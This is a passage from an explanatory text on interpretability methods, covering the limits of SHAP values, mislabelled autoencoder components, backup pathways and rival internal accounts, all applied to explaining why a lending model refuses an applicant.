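These SHAP values were averages over 2,000 reviews, and they tended to get the direction of the effect wrong. When Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated the values for one review at a time and removed active components, the values predicted the direction slightly better than chance, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09. An explanation of one refusal should therefore use values calculated for that applicant, but even those would be a poor substitute for the intervention.

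Another test used reviews edited in known ways. When the edit added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a component whose activity had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When the edit deleted the only emotional word, SHAP did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. If the same holds for credit files, SHAP would be least reliable when a refusal depends on missing information, such as proof of income.

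### Wrong labels, backup pathways and rival accounts

An intervention can show that a component affected a decision even if the component's label is wrong. The component labelled "repayment burden" might respond to any large number in the file. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They scored each autoencoder on how well descriptions of its components predicted when they would activate, and on how well strengthening those components steered the model's text towards the described concept. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, meaning that the autoencoder with better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Among the components that steered best, the relationship disappeared. A label can therefore accurately describe when a component is active but not what it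 does.

The component's measured effect, a third of the difference, remains valid even if its label turns out to be wrong. To test the label, the analyst can use files that distinguish it from a rival label, such as one with a large savings balance and small repayments. She can also repeat the labelling on a model with random weights, as Roy and colleagues did, to see whether equally convincing labels appear when the model has learned nothing.

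Backup pathways cause the opposite error, in which removal has no effect although the component matters. Suppose two components, A and B, both equal 1 for the applicant and 0 for the matched case, and

log-odds of refusal = −0.3 + 1.5 × (the larger of A and B).

Removing either component alone leaves the log-odds at 1.2, just as correcting one of two faults does not help an applicant when either is enough for refusal. Xie and Al-Moubayed similarly warn that some component may carry the effect even when a removal changes nothing. The analyst can remove both components together, which lowers the log-odds to −0.3. She can also copy A from the applicant into the matched case, which raises that case's log-odds from −0.3 to 1.2. She canntry every combination of thousands of components, so she should describe a removal that has no effect as a result about that component alone.

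The hardest problem is that several internal accounts can fit equally well. In the earlier example, the applicant's state was (2, 1.5). Suppose that only the second number affects the verdict and that the matched case has the state (2, 0). In one autoencoder, the direction (0, 1) belongs to a component labelled "low income", whose value is 1.5 for the applicant and 0 for the matched case. Copying the 0 into the applicant's state removes the whole difference in verdict. A second autoencoder represents the applicant's state as 2.5 times the direction (0.8, 0.6), labelled "financial strain", and the matched state as 2 times (1, 0), with a "strain" value of 0. Copying that value also sets the applicant's second number to 0 and removes the whole difference in verdict. Both accounts pass the test perfectly, but the bank would report a different reason depending on which autoencoder it had used.

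An analyst can use interventions to distinguish the two lending programs discussed earlier, because only one of them calculates financial stress, but she cannot always use them to decide between two descriptions of the same state. She can train several autoencoders and report only the conclusions that hold across all of them, such as that income affects the verdict through the state at a particular layer. If she needs the more specific reason, she can look for cases where the descriptions predict different results, such as a low earner with no debts, and write down each prediction before she copies any states.
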